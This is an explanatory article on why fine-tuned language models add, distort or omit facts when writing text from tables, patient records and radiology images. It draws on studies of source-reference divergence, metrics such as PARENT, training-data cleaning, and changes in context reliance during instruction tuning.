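# Why fine-tuned language models contradict or go beyond their input when turning records into text, and how this differs from open-domain hallucination

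## Generating text from records: the task and its errors

Data-to-text generation is the automatic writing of text from structured data, such as a table, a patient record or a set of facts. Researchers have built data-to-text systems for weather forecasts, basketball reports, restaurant descriptions and hospital notes. The data a system must describe are its input, which much of the literature calls the "context" or the "source". Early systems followed hand-written rules and templates. Most recent ones are neural language models that learn the task from examples. Their prose is usually smooth, but they may mention a disease that the record does not list, change a dose or skip a drug.

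*An Extensive Evaluation of Factual Consistency in Large Language Models* (Mahapatra and Garain, 2024) distinguishes three common types of input: tables, graphs of linked facts, and meaning representations, which are short lists of attributes such as a restaurant's name, cuisine and price range. With any of these, a system has to decide what to say and how to say it (Wiseman, Shieber and Rush, 2017, *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*). Rule-based systems made these decisions in separate modules, whereas a neural model makes them together. How much a system can leave out depends on the task. A system that describes a restaurant from three facts should normally express all three, while a report on a basketball game can mention only a fraction of the statistics.

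### From a record to a sentence

Take an invented patient record:

```
Age:        71
Diagnosis:  heart failure
Severity:   moderate
Drug:       furosemide, 40 mg daily
Drug:       ramipril, 5 mg daily
Potassium:  4.1 mmol/L
```

A language model reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), so the record must first be converted into one. Researchers call this conversion linearisation. Here it might give "age: 71 | diagnosis: heart failure | severity: moderate", and so on to the potassium value. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023) shows a larger input, a basketball game written in JSON, a common text format for data, with labels such as "pts" for points and "reb" for rebounds beside each player's numbers. The conversion is a simple formatting job, which the linguist van Deemter (2024) calls "almost trivial" in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*,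 but it removes the rows and columns. The model must then use labels and word order to work out which number belongs to which player.

The model then writes one token at a time. At each step *t* it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the input *x* and the tokens it has already written: p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁). The probability of a whole text is the product of the steps:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

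A decoding rule uses these probabilities to choose each token. The simplest rule always takes the most probable one. Mahapatra and Garain used nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.95. Suppose the model gives "40" a probability of 0.90 as the furosemide dose and "80" a probability of 0.06. Both are in the set, so sampling produces the wrong dose about once in 16 attempts.

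The model may give "40" a high probability because the record lists that dose, because it is a very common dose of furosemide, or both. A model that has processed a great deal of medical text may favour a common dose without using the record at all. It would then be relying on parametric knowledge, which is what a model has stored in its weights. Most of this knowledge comes from pretraining, the long initial training on general text. When the record and the stored knowledge agree, the output alone is not enough to tell which of them produced it. If the record listed 20 mg instead, the two would disagree, which researchers call a knowledge conflict.

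Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on examples of one task or domain. In supervised fine-tuning for data-to-text generation, each example pairs an input with a reference text, which is a human-written description of that input. Training adjusts the weights θ to make the reference texts more probable, by lowering this sum over all examples and all tokens:

L(θ) = − Σ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

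If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds about 0.7 to the training loss (in natural logarithms), compared with about 4.6 at a probability of 0.01. The same formula applies to a dose and to the word "the", although a wrong dose matters far more to a patient. The loss does not depend on how the model arrived at a probability, so correctly guessing a typical dose can lower it as much as reading the dose off the record. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, point out that training of this kind does not necessarily reward a model for staying with its source. When a reference text mentions something that its input lacks, training also rewards the model for giving that content a high probability.

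Fine-tuning therefore changes the probabilities but not the procedure. A model with only general pretraining might continue a linearised record with more fields, whereas after fine-tuning it continues with a description in the style of the reference texts. The amount of training can be modest. Mahapatra and Garain fine-tuned twelve models with three passes over each dataset, using a method that freezes the pretrained weights and trains only small matrices added to them. Some of the models were encoder-decoders, in which one part of the network processes the input and another generates the text. The rest were decoder-only models, which process the record and its description as a single sequence.

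Nearly all of these models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that pass along a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes how relevant the other available tokens are to the current one and adds a weighted mix of their contents to the current vector. This lets the "40" in the record reach the position where the model is about to write a dose. Feed-forward layers work on each position separately. They multiply the vector by a large matrix, apply a simple non-linear function and multiply the result by another matrix. These layers hold most of the weights in a typical transformer, and much of the research on stored facts focuses on them.

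### One record, four outputs

The table shows four texts that a model might write from the invented record.

| Output | Result |
|---|---|
| A 71-year-old with moderate heart failure takes furosemide 40 mg and ramipril 5 mg daily. Potassium is 4.1 mmol/L. | Correct |
| A 71-year-old with moderate heart failure *and type 2 diabetes* takes furosemide 40 mg and ramipril 5 mg daily. Potassium is 4.1 mmol/L. | Addition |
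| A 71-year-old with *severe* heart failure takes furosemide 40 mg and ramipril 5 mg daily. Potassium is 4.1 mmol/L. | Distortion |
| A 71-year-old with moderate heart failure takes furosemide 40 mg daily. Potassium is 4.1 mmol/L. | Omission |

An addition is a statement that the input neither contains nor implies. A distortion is an input fact that the output gets wrong, for example by changing a number, name or side of the body. An omission is an input fact that the output should state but does not. In *Differences in Semantic Errors Made by Different Types of Data-to-text Systems*, Huidrom, Belz and Lorandi (2024) identify additions as errors an editor can repair by deleting something, and omissions as errors an editor can repair by inserting something. Their wording excludes passages that express an input fact incorrectly. These are distortions, which an editor repairs by replacing the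 incorrect text.

Some distortions use only names and values that appear in the record. If the output swapped two doses, giving furosemide at 5 mg and ramipril at 40 mg, a checker that only looked for each number in the input would pass the text.

Other cases are borderline. Gardent, in *Semantically Consistent LLM-Based Text Generation*, gives the record of a 45-year-old man with a persistent cough, pneumonia and treatment with "antibiotics". One output says that he receives amoxicillin, and Gardent marks it incorrect. Amoxicillin is an antibiotic, so the output doesn't contradict the record, but it is an addition because it is more specific than the input allows. Gardent's correct version mentions "a cough" but drops "persistent". A strict reader could call that an omission, depending on the purpose of the text.

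### Faithful and factual

A statement is faithful if the input supports it, and factual if it is true of the world. The two are easy to confuse because they usually go together, but a statement can have either property without the other.

If the model writes "furosemide, a diuretic", the phrase is factual but unfaithful. Furosemide is a diuretic, a drug that makes the body pass more water, but the record does not say so. The diabetes in the table would also be factual but unfaithful if the patient had it and nobody had entered it. If the patient really takes 20 mg of furosemide and a clerk typed 40, the output in the first row is false but faithful, because it repeats the clerk's error.

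The second case occurs in real training data. Course slides from the University of Illinois reproduce an input about the astronaut Buzz Aldrin that gives his time in space as 52 minutes. One of the human-written texts for it says that he "spent 52 minutes in space" as part of Apollo 11, a mission that lasted eight days. The writer followed the input correctly, and the error is in the database. A model that corrected it would be unfaithful by the standard of the task.

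Researchers disagree about whether a true addition counts as an error. Maynez and colleagues studied single-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. In one of their examples, a fine-tuned model correctly added "2016" to its summary of an article on the London mayoral race that never mentions the year. They accept such additions when they are factual and improve the summary, but more than 90% of the additions their annotators found were wrong. Those models date from 2020 or earlier, and news summaries leave more room for background knowledge than descriptions of tables do. For data-to-text generation, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, describe the tolerance for unsupported content as very low. The practical reason is that someone who has only the generated text, such as a medical note, cannot tell a true addition from a false one.

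Even so, annotators do not always apply the rule strictly. In a pilot study on commercial advertisements, van Deemter encouraged them to overlook phrases about a place's "amazing atmosphere", which no input supports but which would be hard to prove false.

These two terms don't describe omissions well. Every statement in the last row of the table is faithful, but a doctor who relied on the text would not know about the ramipril. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, measured the problem on explanations of Formula 1 race strategy, where software can list every fact an explanation should cover. Precision is the share of a text's claims that the data support, so a score based on precision alone favours a model that makes few claims. Recall is the share of the listed facts that the text states correctly. In Portuguese, grok-4.3 had the highest precision of the six general-purpose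 models tested, 0.89, but its recall was only 0.46, and it ranked last when the score combined the two.

Santillana fine-tuned small models on the same task, and they reached about 0.99 precision and 0.97 recall. Software wrote their training texts by filling templates with the data, and the models reproduced those templates. The result therefore shows what fine-tuning can do with clean, uniform examples, but it does not carry over to texts that people wrote freely.

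### Intrinsic, extrinsic and other names

Most papers on these errors use the older terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination, but they don't all define them the same way. Maynez and colleagues defined them by where the material comes from. An intrinsic hallucination misuses content in the source, and an extrinsic one adds content from outside it. Ji and colleagues kept the terms but defined them by the output's logical relation to the source. Intrinsic output contradicts the source, and extrinsic output can be neither supported nor contradicted by it.

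The tests often agree, but they differ on one summary in the mayoral example, which called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". The article names Khan as a candidate and does not say whether he had ever held the office. Maynez and colleagues count this error as intrinsic because the summary recombines terms from the article. Under the later definition it looks extrinsic, because the article does not rule it out.

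van Deemter rebuilt the scheme from the relation "follows from". If the output follows from the input but not the reverse, the output is too weak. If the input follows from the output but not the reverse, the output is too strong. If neither follows from the other, the two may be logically independent or may contradict each other. Applied to the patient record, the definitions come out like this:

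| Error | Maynez and colleagues | Ji and colleagues | van Deemter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds type 2 diabetes | Extrinsic | Extrinsic | Too strong |
| Swaps the two doses | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Contradiction |
| Writes "severe" for "moderate" | Unclear: the word is not in the record | Intrinsic | Contradiction |
| Leaves out ramipril | No category | No category | Too weak |

As a rule of thumb, additions are extrinsic hallucinations and distortions are intrinsic ones. Omissions fit neither of these older categories, as van Deemter notes of the survey. The gap persists in current work. For *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026), three researchers marked passages in each output as an incorrect fact, not checkable, misleading or other, but a missing fact leaves no passage to mark. Huidrom and colleagues instead had annotators mark omissions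 in the input. They also avoided the word "hallucination" because of its meaning in psychology.

*Dehallucinating Parallel Context Extension for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024), by contrast, counts omission as a kind of hallucination. It also uses "extrinsic" only for output not grounded in the pretraining data or world knowledge, and calls errors against a supplied text "in-context hallucination". "Extrinsic hallucination" may therefore refer to an unsupported line in a patient summary in one paper and a false answer from memory in another.

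Errors are hard to label even when they are clearly defined. Calò (2026), in *Automatically Expressing the Meaning of Logical Formulae in Natural Language*, applied a logic-based scheme to real data-to-text domains, and human annotators using it reached only low to modest accuracy. Published error counts therefore include some labelling mistakes.

### The main test beds

Four collections supply much of the evidence on these errors. WebNLG pairs small sets of facts from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, with short texts that annotators wrote to express all of them. Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, and the inputs that Huidrom and colleagues sampled hold one to seven triples. *ToTTo* (Parikh, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced a collection of the same name with over 120,000 training examples. Each consists of a Wikipedia table with a few highlighted cells and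 one sentence describing them, which annotators edited to remove unsupported phrases. RotoWire, from Wiseman and colleagues, covers about 4,900 basketball games, each with 628 records on average and a professionally written summary of some 337 words. MIMIC is a hospital database rather than a ready-made set of input-text pairs. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes its current generation, which holds measurements, orders, diagnoses, procedures and treatments from a Boston hospital. A companion release on the medical data repository PhysioNet adds 331,794 discharge summaries from 145,915 patients. According to the documentation from MIT, patient and admission numbers link the notes to the tables, so researchers can pair a patient's data with what a doctor wrote. Some studies use only the notes and have a model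 turn one part of a note into another, which is closer to summarisation.

### Hallucination without an input

Open-domain hallucination is a false statement by a model that answers from parametric knowledge, with no input to check it against. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, give the example of a model that names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse. The prompt contains no facts about the prize, so the answer can be checked for truth but not, like text generated from records, for faithfulness to an input. Many recent papers use one word for both situations. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, for instance, apply "hallucination" to output that is factually incorrect, unsupported or unfaithful to its context. Whether an answer counts as a hallucination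 can also depend on the task. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and, when asked where he lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summarisation might call the reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies open-domain questions might call it correct.

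## Training texts that state facts missing from their inputs

WikiBio is a large dataset that pairs the opening sentences of Wikipedia biographies (the reference texts) with the tables of facts from the same pages. The table for the musician Michael Dahlquist contains his dates of birth and death, his birthplace and his occupation, drummer. The reference text adds that he played in the Seattle band Silkworm, which is not in the table. Researchers call such a mismatch source-reference divergence. In *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019) had three crowd workers check each pair in a sample from WikiBio. For 62% of the pairs, a majority of the workers found information in the reference text that was missing from the table. This figure is approximate because the workers sometimes disagreed about what a reader can reasonably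 infer from a table.

The sentence about Dahlquist is true, but its writer knew facts that aren't in the table. A model trained on many such sentences learns to make statements it has no basis for.

### How the training loss rewards additions

Suppose that a training set contains 1,000 records much like the heart-failure record above, and that none of them mentions diabetes. In 300 cases the doctor's text nevertheless says that the patient has type 2 diabetes, because the doctor knew this from elsewhere. Let e be the share of texts with the statement, here 0.3, and let q be the probability that the model gives to the statement for a record of this kind. The choice between making and not making the statement then adds, on average, this much to the training loss:

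L(q) = − e log q − (1 − e) log(1 − q)

The left-hand term comes from the texts that mention diabetes and the right-hand term from those that don't. The loss is lowest where its derivative is zero:

− e/q + (1 − e)/(1 − q) = 0, which gives q = e

So the model's average loss is lowest, at 0.61, when it gives diabetes a probability of 0.3. A model that gave the statement a probability of only 0.01 would have an average loss of 1.39, and training would push it towards adding the disease more often. The same argument applies to each of the statement's several tokens.

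The model's output depends on the decoding rule. Plain sampling mentions diabetes about as often as the training texts did, so about 300 of 1,000 new patients with similar records would get a text that mentions it. If 30% of the new patients really have the disease, about 90 of those texts would be right by chance and 210 would be wrong. Every training text was true of its own patient, but the new records don't show which patients have diabetes.

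Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so a statement found in only some of the training texts is generated either always or never. If the model has only two ways to continue, its output never mentions diabetes at e = 0.3 and always mentions it at e = 0.6. With more options, a statement found in a minority of texts can still be the most probable. If the 70% of texts without diabetes continue in four equally common ways, each has a probability of 0.175, and greedy decoding picks diabetes, at 0.3, every time. Nucleus sampling with a cut-off of 0.95 removes the statement only when the alternatives already add up to 0.95, so it helps only with rare additions.

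Most outputs can contain an addition even if each particular addition is uncommon. If a type of record has five possible additions, each made independently with a probability of 0.3, a sampled text contains at least one of them 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). Once the model has started an addition, it also has to supply the details, which it chooses by the same rule. For example, after "type 2 diabetes, for which he takes", the likely next word is a common diabetes drug.

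The result q = e holds for a model that has fitted its training data well, when the record contains no clue about whether the text will include the statement. If the statement is more common in texts whose records show high blood sugar readings, the model learns a higher share for those records than for others. After a short fine-tuning run, q may still lie between the pretrained model's initial probability and e.

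### Why doctors write more than the record holds

Doctors who write discharge summaries have seen the patient and have usually read other documents, so they can include facts that are missing from the inpatient record. Ando, Okumura and colleagues (2022), in *Is artificial intelligence capable of generating hospital discharge summaries from inpatient records?*, traced the sources of the content in 24 discharge summaries from five Japanese hospitals. They split the summaries into 772 segments, each with a single piece of medical information. Software compared the word pairs in each segment with the patient's inpatient record, and a language researcher and two medical professionals then checked the 408 segments that matched poorly. In all, 39% of the segments came from outside the record. Paraphrasing doesn't explain this figure, because the checkers counted anything a professional could infer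 from the record as coming from it.

Of the outside material, 43% came from the patient's earlier records and 18% from referral documents. Another 11% came from no document and included doctors' reasoning, plans made at discharge, and stock remarks about normal conditions, such as "able to eat". In passages about the hospital stay, this share was 30%. Diagnoses and suspicions were especially likely to have no source in the record, at 53% and 58%. The share of outside material ranged from 23% at one hospital to 60% at another, which Ando and colleagues attribute to differences in their record systems. By the argument above, the same model fine-tuned on data from each of these two hospitals would learn to add unsupported material at very different rates.

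According to a more recent paper, *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, the information a summary needs is also scattered across admission notes, ward-round entries, operation notes and test results, and there may be no single clinician with an overview of it all.

Research datasets contain only some of the records the doctor could consult, so more of the facts in a reference text are missing from its input. MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the MIMIC hospital database, reliably includes only certain kinds of notes, such as those from intensive care and radiology. In *Towards Clinical Encounter Summarization*, Shing, Shivade and colleagues (2021) therefore kept only hospital stays with at least one admission note, about 10% of the total. They also point out that the notes for one stay can exceed what a model can take in. If software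 cuts off the excess, the input may lack evidence that the database contains for a sentence in the reference text.

Adams, Shing and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization*, measured how often reference texts state facts missing from their inputs. They used the "brief hospital course" of each MIMIC-III discharge summary, a section that recounts the patient's stay, as the reference text and all earlier notes from the stay as the input. Software extracted every diagnosis, drug, procedure, treatment and test from the reference texts and found a match in the notes for only 60% of them. They also judged each sentence, using these matches and a test of similarity in meaning, and found that 59% of about a million reference sentences lacked full support.

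Divergence therefore depends on which input a text is paired with, and the same sentence may be supported in one dataset and unsupported in another. Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, used the brief hospital course as the input and the doctor's instructions to the patient as the reference text. Two final-year medical students marked everything in 100 of these reference texts that the input did not support, apart from general medical advice. They found 286 passages, of which 271 added information and 15 contradicted the input. The researchers stress that most of these passages are not mistakes by the doctors, who could draw on far more than the brief hospital course.

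### Detecting divergence and scoring around it

Expert annotation is slow. Marking these 100 texts took each student 30 hours. Filippova (2020), in *Controlled Hallucinations*, proposed a test that needs no annotators. She trained two models of the same design on the same reference texts. One model receives the input *x*, and the other sees only the preceding words of the text. The input normally helps with prediction. If a table includes a birth month, the model that sees the table gives that month a high probability, while the other model spreads its probability over all twelve. When the reference text contains something that the table lacks, the table can make the prediction worse. The divergence score of a text is the share of its tokens for which this happens:

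hal(x, y) = (1/n) × (number of steps t at which p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁) > p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) and the model with the input predicted a different token)

Here *n* is the length of the text. Suppose a table lists someone's profession as writer but gives no nationality, and the reference text is "[first name] [last name] is a French writer". After "is a", the model with the table assigns a high probability to "writer" and a very low one to "French". The model without the table has learned that a nationality often comes next, so it assigns "French" a somewhat higher probability. "French" is the one token in six that counts against the text, so the score is 1/6, or about 0.17.

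The test can miss additions that are common in the training data, because the model with the input has trained on the same divergent texts. If most of them add a nationality, that model learns to predict one as well, and the comparison no longer detects the addition. In one of Filippova's examples, a reference text that describes a man as a "yugoslav footballer and manager" scores zero, although his table does not mention Yugoslavia.

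Filippova kept all the WikiBio training examples but sorted them into five groups by score. She put a tag for the group in front of each input and always used the cleanest group's tag when generating. Raters judged 66% of the resulting sentences fully faithful, compared with 51% for the same network without tags, and the sentences still covered 4.5 table cells on average. Tags based on simple word overlap between table and text raised the share to 76%, but coverage fell to 4.3 cells. A model trained only on the cleanest fifth of the data conveyed less of the content, with recall down from 42.0 to 37.7, and precision barely improved. These were small networks without pretraining, so the exact numbers are mainly of historical interest.

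Divergence also spoils the usual way of scoring outputs. Common metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the word sequences that an output shares with the reference text. An output can thus gain from repeating an unsupported statement and lose from including a correct fact that the human writer skipped. Dhingra and colleagues designed a metric, PARENT, that compares the output with both the reference text and the table. For every sequence *g* of one to four words, it first estimates how well the table supports it. In the simplest version this is the share of words in *g* that occur in the table, w(g). Precision for sequences of a given length is then

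E_p = Σ c(g) [ r(g) + (1 − r(g)) w(g) ] / Σ c(g)

where c(g) is how often *g* occurs in the output and r(g) is the share of those occurrences that the reference text matches. A sequence earns full credit if the reference text contains it, and otherwise as much credit as the table gives it. There are two kinds of recall, one against the reference text R and one against the table T:

E_r(R) = Σ m(g) w(g) / Σ c_R(g) w(g)

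E_r(T) = (1/K) Σ LCS(v_k, G) / |v_k|

In the formula for R, c_R(g) counts *g* in the reference text and m(g) counts the occurrences that the output shares with it. The weight w(g) removes content such as "Silkworm" from the calculation, so a model loses nothing by not knowing it. In the formula for T, the table has K values, |v_k| is the number of words in the value v_k, and LCS is the length of the longest series of those words that appears in the same order in the output G. PARENT averages E_p and E_r(R) over the four sequence lengths with a geometric mean and combines everything as follows:

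E_r = E_r(R)^(1 − λ) × E_r(T)^λ

PARENT = 2 E_p E_r / (E_p + E_r)

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the table matters for recall. Dhingra and colleagues illustrate the effect with three invented outputs for Dahlquist's table, which all begin with his name and dates:

| What the rest of the output says, paraphrased | BLEU | ROUGE | PARENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| He drummed for the Grateful Dead, a band from California | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
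| He was a drummer | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| He was a drummer and came from Seattle, Washington | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

BLEU ranks the false sentence highest, and ROUGE ranks the most informative correct one lowest. PARENT ranks them as a reader with the table would. On WikiBio, its average correlation with human rankings of whole systems was 0.84, compared with 0.48 for BLEU and about zero for ROUGE. It matched human preferences for only 60% of individual sentence pairs, so it is better suited to comparing systems than to checking a single text.

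PARENT also gives full credit for unsupported words that match the reference text. Its designers considered such matches unlikely, which is reasonable for the name of an obscure band but less so for stock phrases, because a model trained on divergent texts will often reproduce them.

### Removing unsupported statements from the training texts

To test whether divergent training texts cause additions, Hegselmann and colleagues removed or replaced the 286 marked passages by hand, which gave them an original and a cleaned version of the same 100 texts. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from 2023, on each version. They did not fine-tune GPT-4, but included five examples from one version or the other in its prompt. The students then marked errors in summaries for 20 new patients, without knowing which model had written each summary.

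Llama 2 made 2.60 errors per summary after training on the original texts and 1.55 after training on the cleaned ones. Over the 20 summaries, additions fell from 49 to 27, while contradictions rose from 3 to 4. This fits the explanation, since the cleaning mostly removed additions. GPT-4 went from 0.70 to 0.40 errors per summary, a difference of only six passages in total. The number of key facts left out per summary barely changed, going from 3.77 to 3.73 for Llama 2 and from 0.93 to 0.97 for GPT-4. However, Llama 2's use of medical jargon rose from 1.05 to 1.68 terms per summary, which is a drawback in a text for patients.

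A million sentences are too many to clean by hand, so Adams and colleagues trained a model to do it. They started from the 417,000 reference sentences that the notes fully supported and used one model to corrupt them, for example by swapping in drugs and diagnoses from similar sentences. A second model learned to restore the original sentence from the corrupted one and the relevant passages of the notes. They then ran this second model on the 595,000 unsupported sentences. One of these says that a patient received Robitussin for her cough. The notes mention her cough and BiPAP, a form of breathing support, but not Robitussin. The rewritten sentence says that she was on BiPAP and had a cough.

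They compared this with other ways of handling bad references, each time fine-tuning Longformer, a model built for long documents. The table's middle column gives the share of medical terms in the outputs that have no match in the notes. The right-hand column gives the share of supported terms in the reference texts that also appear in the outputs.

| Treatment of the training texts | Unsupported terms | Supported terms included |
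|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 48.2% |
| Noise tags, after Filippova | 36.5% | 49.0% |
| Unsupported terms ignored in the loss | 33.8% | 47.7% |
| Poorly supported summaries deleted | 18.4% | 46.9% |
| Unsupported sentences replaced by sentences from the notes | 5.4% | 52.4% |
| Unsupported sentences rewritten, close to the notes | 3.8% | 54.0% |
| Unsupported sentences rewritten more freely | 5.6% | 57.1% |

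Deleting bad summaries from the training data halved the unsupported content that the model added, but its output also lost a little content. Rewriting the bad summaries did much better on both counts, probably because it replaces unsupported content with facts from the notes, which trains the model to use its input. The tags that had worked on WikiBio made almost no difference here.

Rewriting also made the summaries less coherent, which these percentages don't measure. A clinician rated summaries for ten patients on a five-point scale. The model trained on freely rewritten texts scored 3.5 for consistency with the notes, up from 1.5, but its coherence score fell from 3.5 to 2.7. Adams and colleagues suspect that coherence fell because their method rewrites each sentence without regard to its place in the summary. With one rater and ten patients, both changes are rough estimates.

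### Comparisons with scans that the model never saw

Radiology is the clearest case of divergence. The input is an X-ray image instead of a record, but the mechanism is the same. Radiologists usually have the patient's earlier scans, so they write that a shadow is "unchanged" or that fluid "has increased". A model that receives only the current image has no basis for these comparisons. Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, searched the roughly 227,000 reports in MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC, for 18 keywords that typically signal a comparison. They found at least one in 76% of the reports. The share of reports that actually make a comparison is somewhat lower, because a word like "change" can also describe a finding, as in "degenerative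 changes".

Ramesh and colleagues trained a small language model to delete references to earlier scans from radiology reports, which reduced the number of keywords that signal such references by 68%. A report generator trained on the edited reports scored slightly better when its outputs were compared with reports that experts had edited by hand. They say its outputs contained far fewer invented comparisons, but they give no count. Some deletions left fragments such as "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours." Others lost information, because "heart size is stable" may be the only sentence about the heart. The experts who edited the test reports had to replace it with a description of the heart's current size.

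In *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023), the RadTex model referred to earlier scans in 43.0% of its reports. The researchers deleted every training sentence with such a reference and retrained the model from scratch. The references fell by 99.8%, and the model's score for identifying diseases fell by 4.0%. This is the largest effect of any cleaning experiment, but the researchers used the same keyword search to choose which sentences to delete and to count the remaining references, so it would have missed other wordings both times. A sample report from the retrained model still describes part of the chest as "stable in appearance", which implies a comparison with an earlier scan.

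Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024) report a result that seems to contradict this in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*. Their model, already trained on MIMIC-CXR, wrote reports with an average of 1.34 lines referring to an earlier scan. They had GPT-4 remove such references from about 20,000 training reports and fine-tuned the model on the edited versions. Its clinical accuracy scores improved, but its reports still averaged 1.28 such lines. They conclude that better data alone cannot solve the problem.

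Their own counts suggest a simpler explanation. They had chosen reports for their many comparisons, and GPT-4 removed only about 60% of the references, leaving 23,169 lines with references in 19,806 edited reports, or 1.17 per report. The fine-tuned model produced 1.28 per report. It had learned the frequency in its training texts, as the loss requires, and that was almost the same as its frequency before fine-tuning.

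Direct preference optimisation, a different training method, worked much better with the same imperfect edits. Each training example consists of an input *x*, a preferred text y⁺ (here the edited report) and a dispreferred text y⁻ (the original report). The loss compares the model with a frozen copy of its earlier self, p_ref:

L = − log σ( β [ log p_θ(y⁺ | x) / p_ref(y⁺ | x) − log p_θ(y⁻ | x) / p_ref(y⁻ | x) ] )

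The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls when the edited report becomes more probable relative to the original one. It does not reward the model for matching how often a phrase occurs in the edited reports, so the references that GPT-4 missed, which appear in both versions, do little harm. The standard form of the method reduced the references to 0.42 lines per report, and a variant that gave the edited lines twice the weight of the others reduced them to 0.28. In a blind check of 33 cases, however, radiology experts found a clinically significant error in 85% of the variant's reports, compared with 64% for both the starting model and the standard form.

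These experiments used models that are now several generations old, but the problem persists. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) again traces invented comparisons to reports whose writers could see earlier scans, and identifies models trained without that context as the ones at risk. *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering* (February 2026) proposes a new remedy, which adjusts a model's internal vectors. In exploratory annotations, *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (November 2026) found unsupported comparisons in eight of 22 cases.

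### How much of the problem divergence explains

If models learn the frequency of unsupported statements from their training texts, the rates in texts and outputs should be close. Three of the studies provide both numbers:

| Training texts | Unsupported content in the texts | Unsupported content in the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Adams and colleagues, original | about 40% of medical terms | 36.8% of medical terms |
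| Hegselmann and colleagues, original | 2.86 passages per summary | 2.60 passages per summary |
| Banerjee and colleagues, partly cleaned | 1.17 lines per report | 1.28 lines per report |
| Adams and colleagues, unsupported sentences replaced from the notes | none | 5.4% of medical terms |
| Hegselmann and colleagues, cleaned | none marked | 1.55 passages per summary |

When training texts state facts missing from their inputs, the outputs contain roughly as much unsupported content as the texts do. These are overall averages, so they don't prove that models repeat each particular statement as often as it appears in training, but the agreement across three tasks and three ways of counting is unlikely to be a coincidence. Evidence from cleaner data is consistent with this. *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (2021) cites earlier findings that models trained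 on E2E, a collection of restaurant descriptions with only moderate divergence from their inputs, mostly left facts out instead of adding them.

The last two rows don't fit the simple account, which predicts that additions disappear along with the divergence. Measurement error may explain some of the remaining additions. In the study by Hegselmann and colleagues, the two students independently agreed on only about half of the passages they eventually marked, so they probably missed others, which stayed in the "cleaned" texts. Software that matches medical terms can also miss a valid paraphrase and count it as an addition.

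Pretraining probably accounts for another part. Llama 2 was pretrained on an enormous amount of text before it was fine-tuned on the 100 cleaned summaries, and such brief fine-tuning is unlikely to erase what it had learned about how medical texts usually continue. RadTex learned to write reports from the cleaned texts alone, and the comparisons its researchers searched for almost disappeared. The two studies differ in many other ways, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

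GPT-4 can add facts without fine-tuning on the task. In the study by Hegselmann and colleagues, it made 0.45 errors per summary with no examples in its prompt, about as many as with five cleaned examples. With five original examples, it made 0.70. Divergent texts may therefore encourage additions even when they appear only in the prompt, but these averages are based on totals of just 9, 8 and 14 passages. Models also occasionally add facts in tasks that require nothing beyond the input. In *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (2026), an open-weight model only had to sort the content of existing reports into templates, but medical residents flagged unsupported content in 1.0% of the X-ray reports and 1.5% of the CT reports.

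## How fine-tuning changes a model's reliance on its input

Hegselmann and colleagues still found additions in model outputs after they removed the marked unsupported passages from their training texts. Training on clean texts does not reward unsupported statements, but it also does not guarantee that a model learns to use its input, because correctly guessing a common dose lowers the loss as much as reading it from the input. Guessing and reading give different results only when the input is unusual. Researchers therefore measure context reliance, which is how often a model follows its input when the input conflicts with the model's parametric knowledge.

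Most of these measurements come from question answering, where a supplied passage supports one short answer and the model's stored knowledge supports another. Most also concern instruction tuning, which means fine-tuning a pretrained model on a broad mix of requests and responses to make it a general assistant.

### A rise followed by a fall

Instruction tuning can at first make a model better at using a passage that a user supplies, as expected, and then make it worse as training continues. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, fine-tuned three open-weight models with about seven billion weights each (Llama 2, Pythia and Mistral) on three instruction collections (TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca). Every 50 training steps, they asked the models questions about passages that contradict well-known facts. Llama 2 gave the passage's answer about 30% of the time before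 training on TULU, about 60% early in training, and around 35% later. This rise and fall, which the researchers call context-parametric inversion, appeared across all three model families and all three collections.

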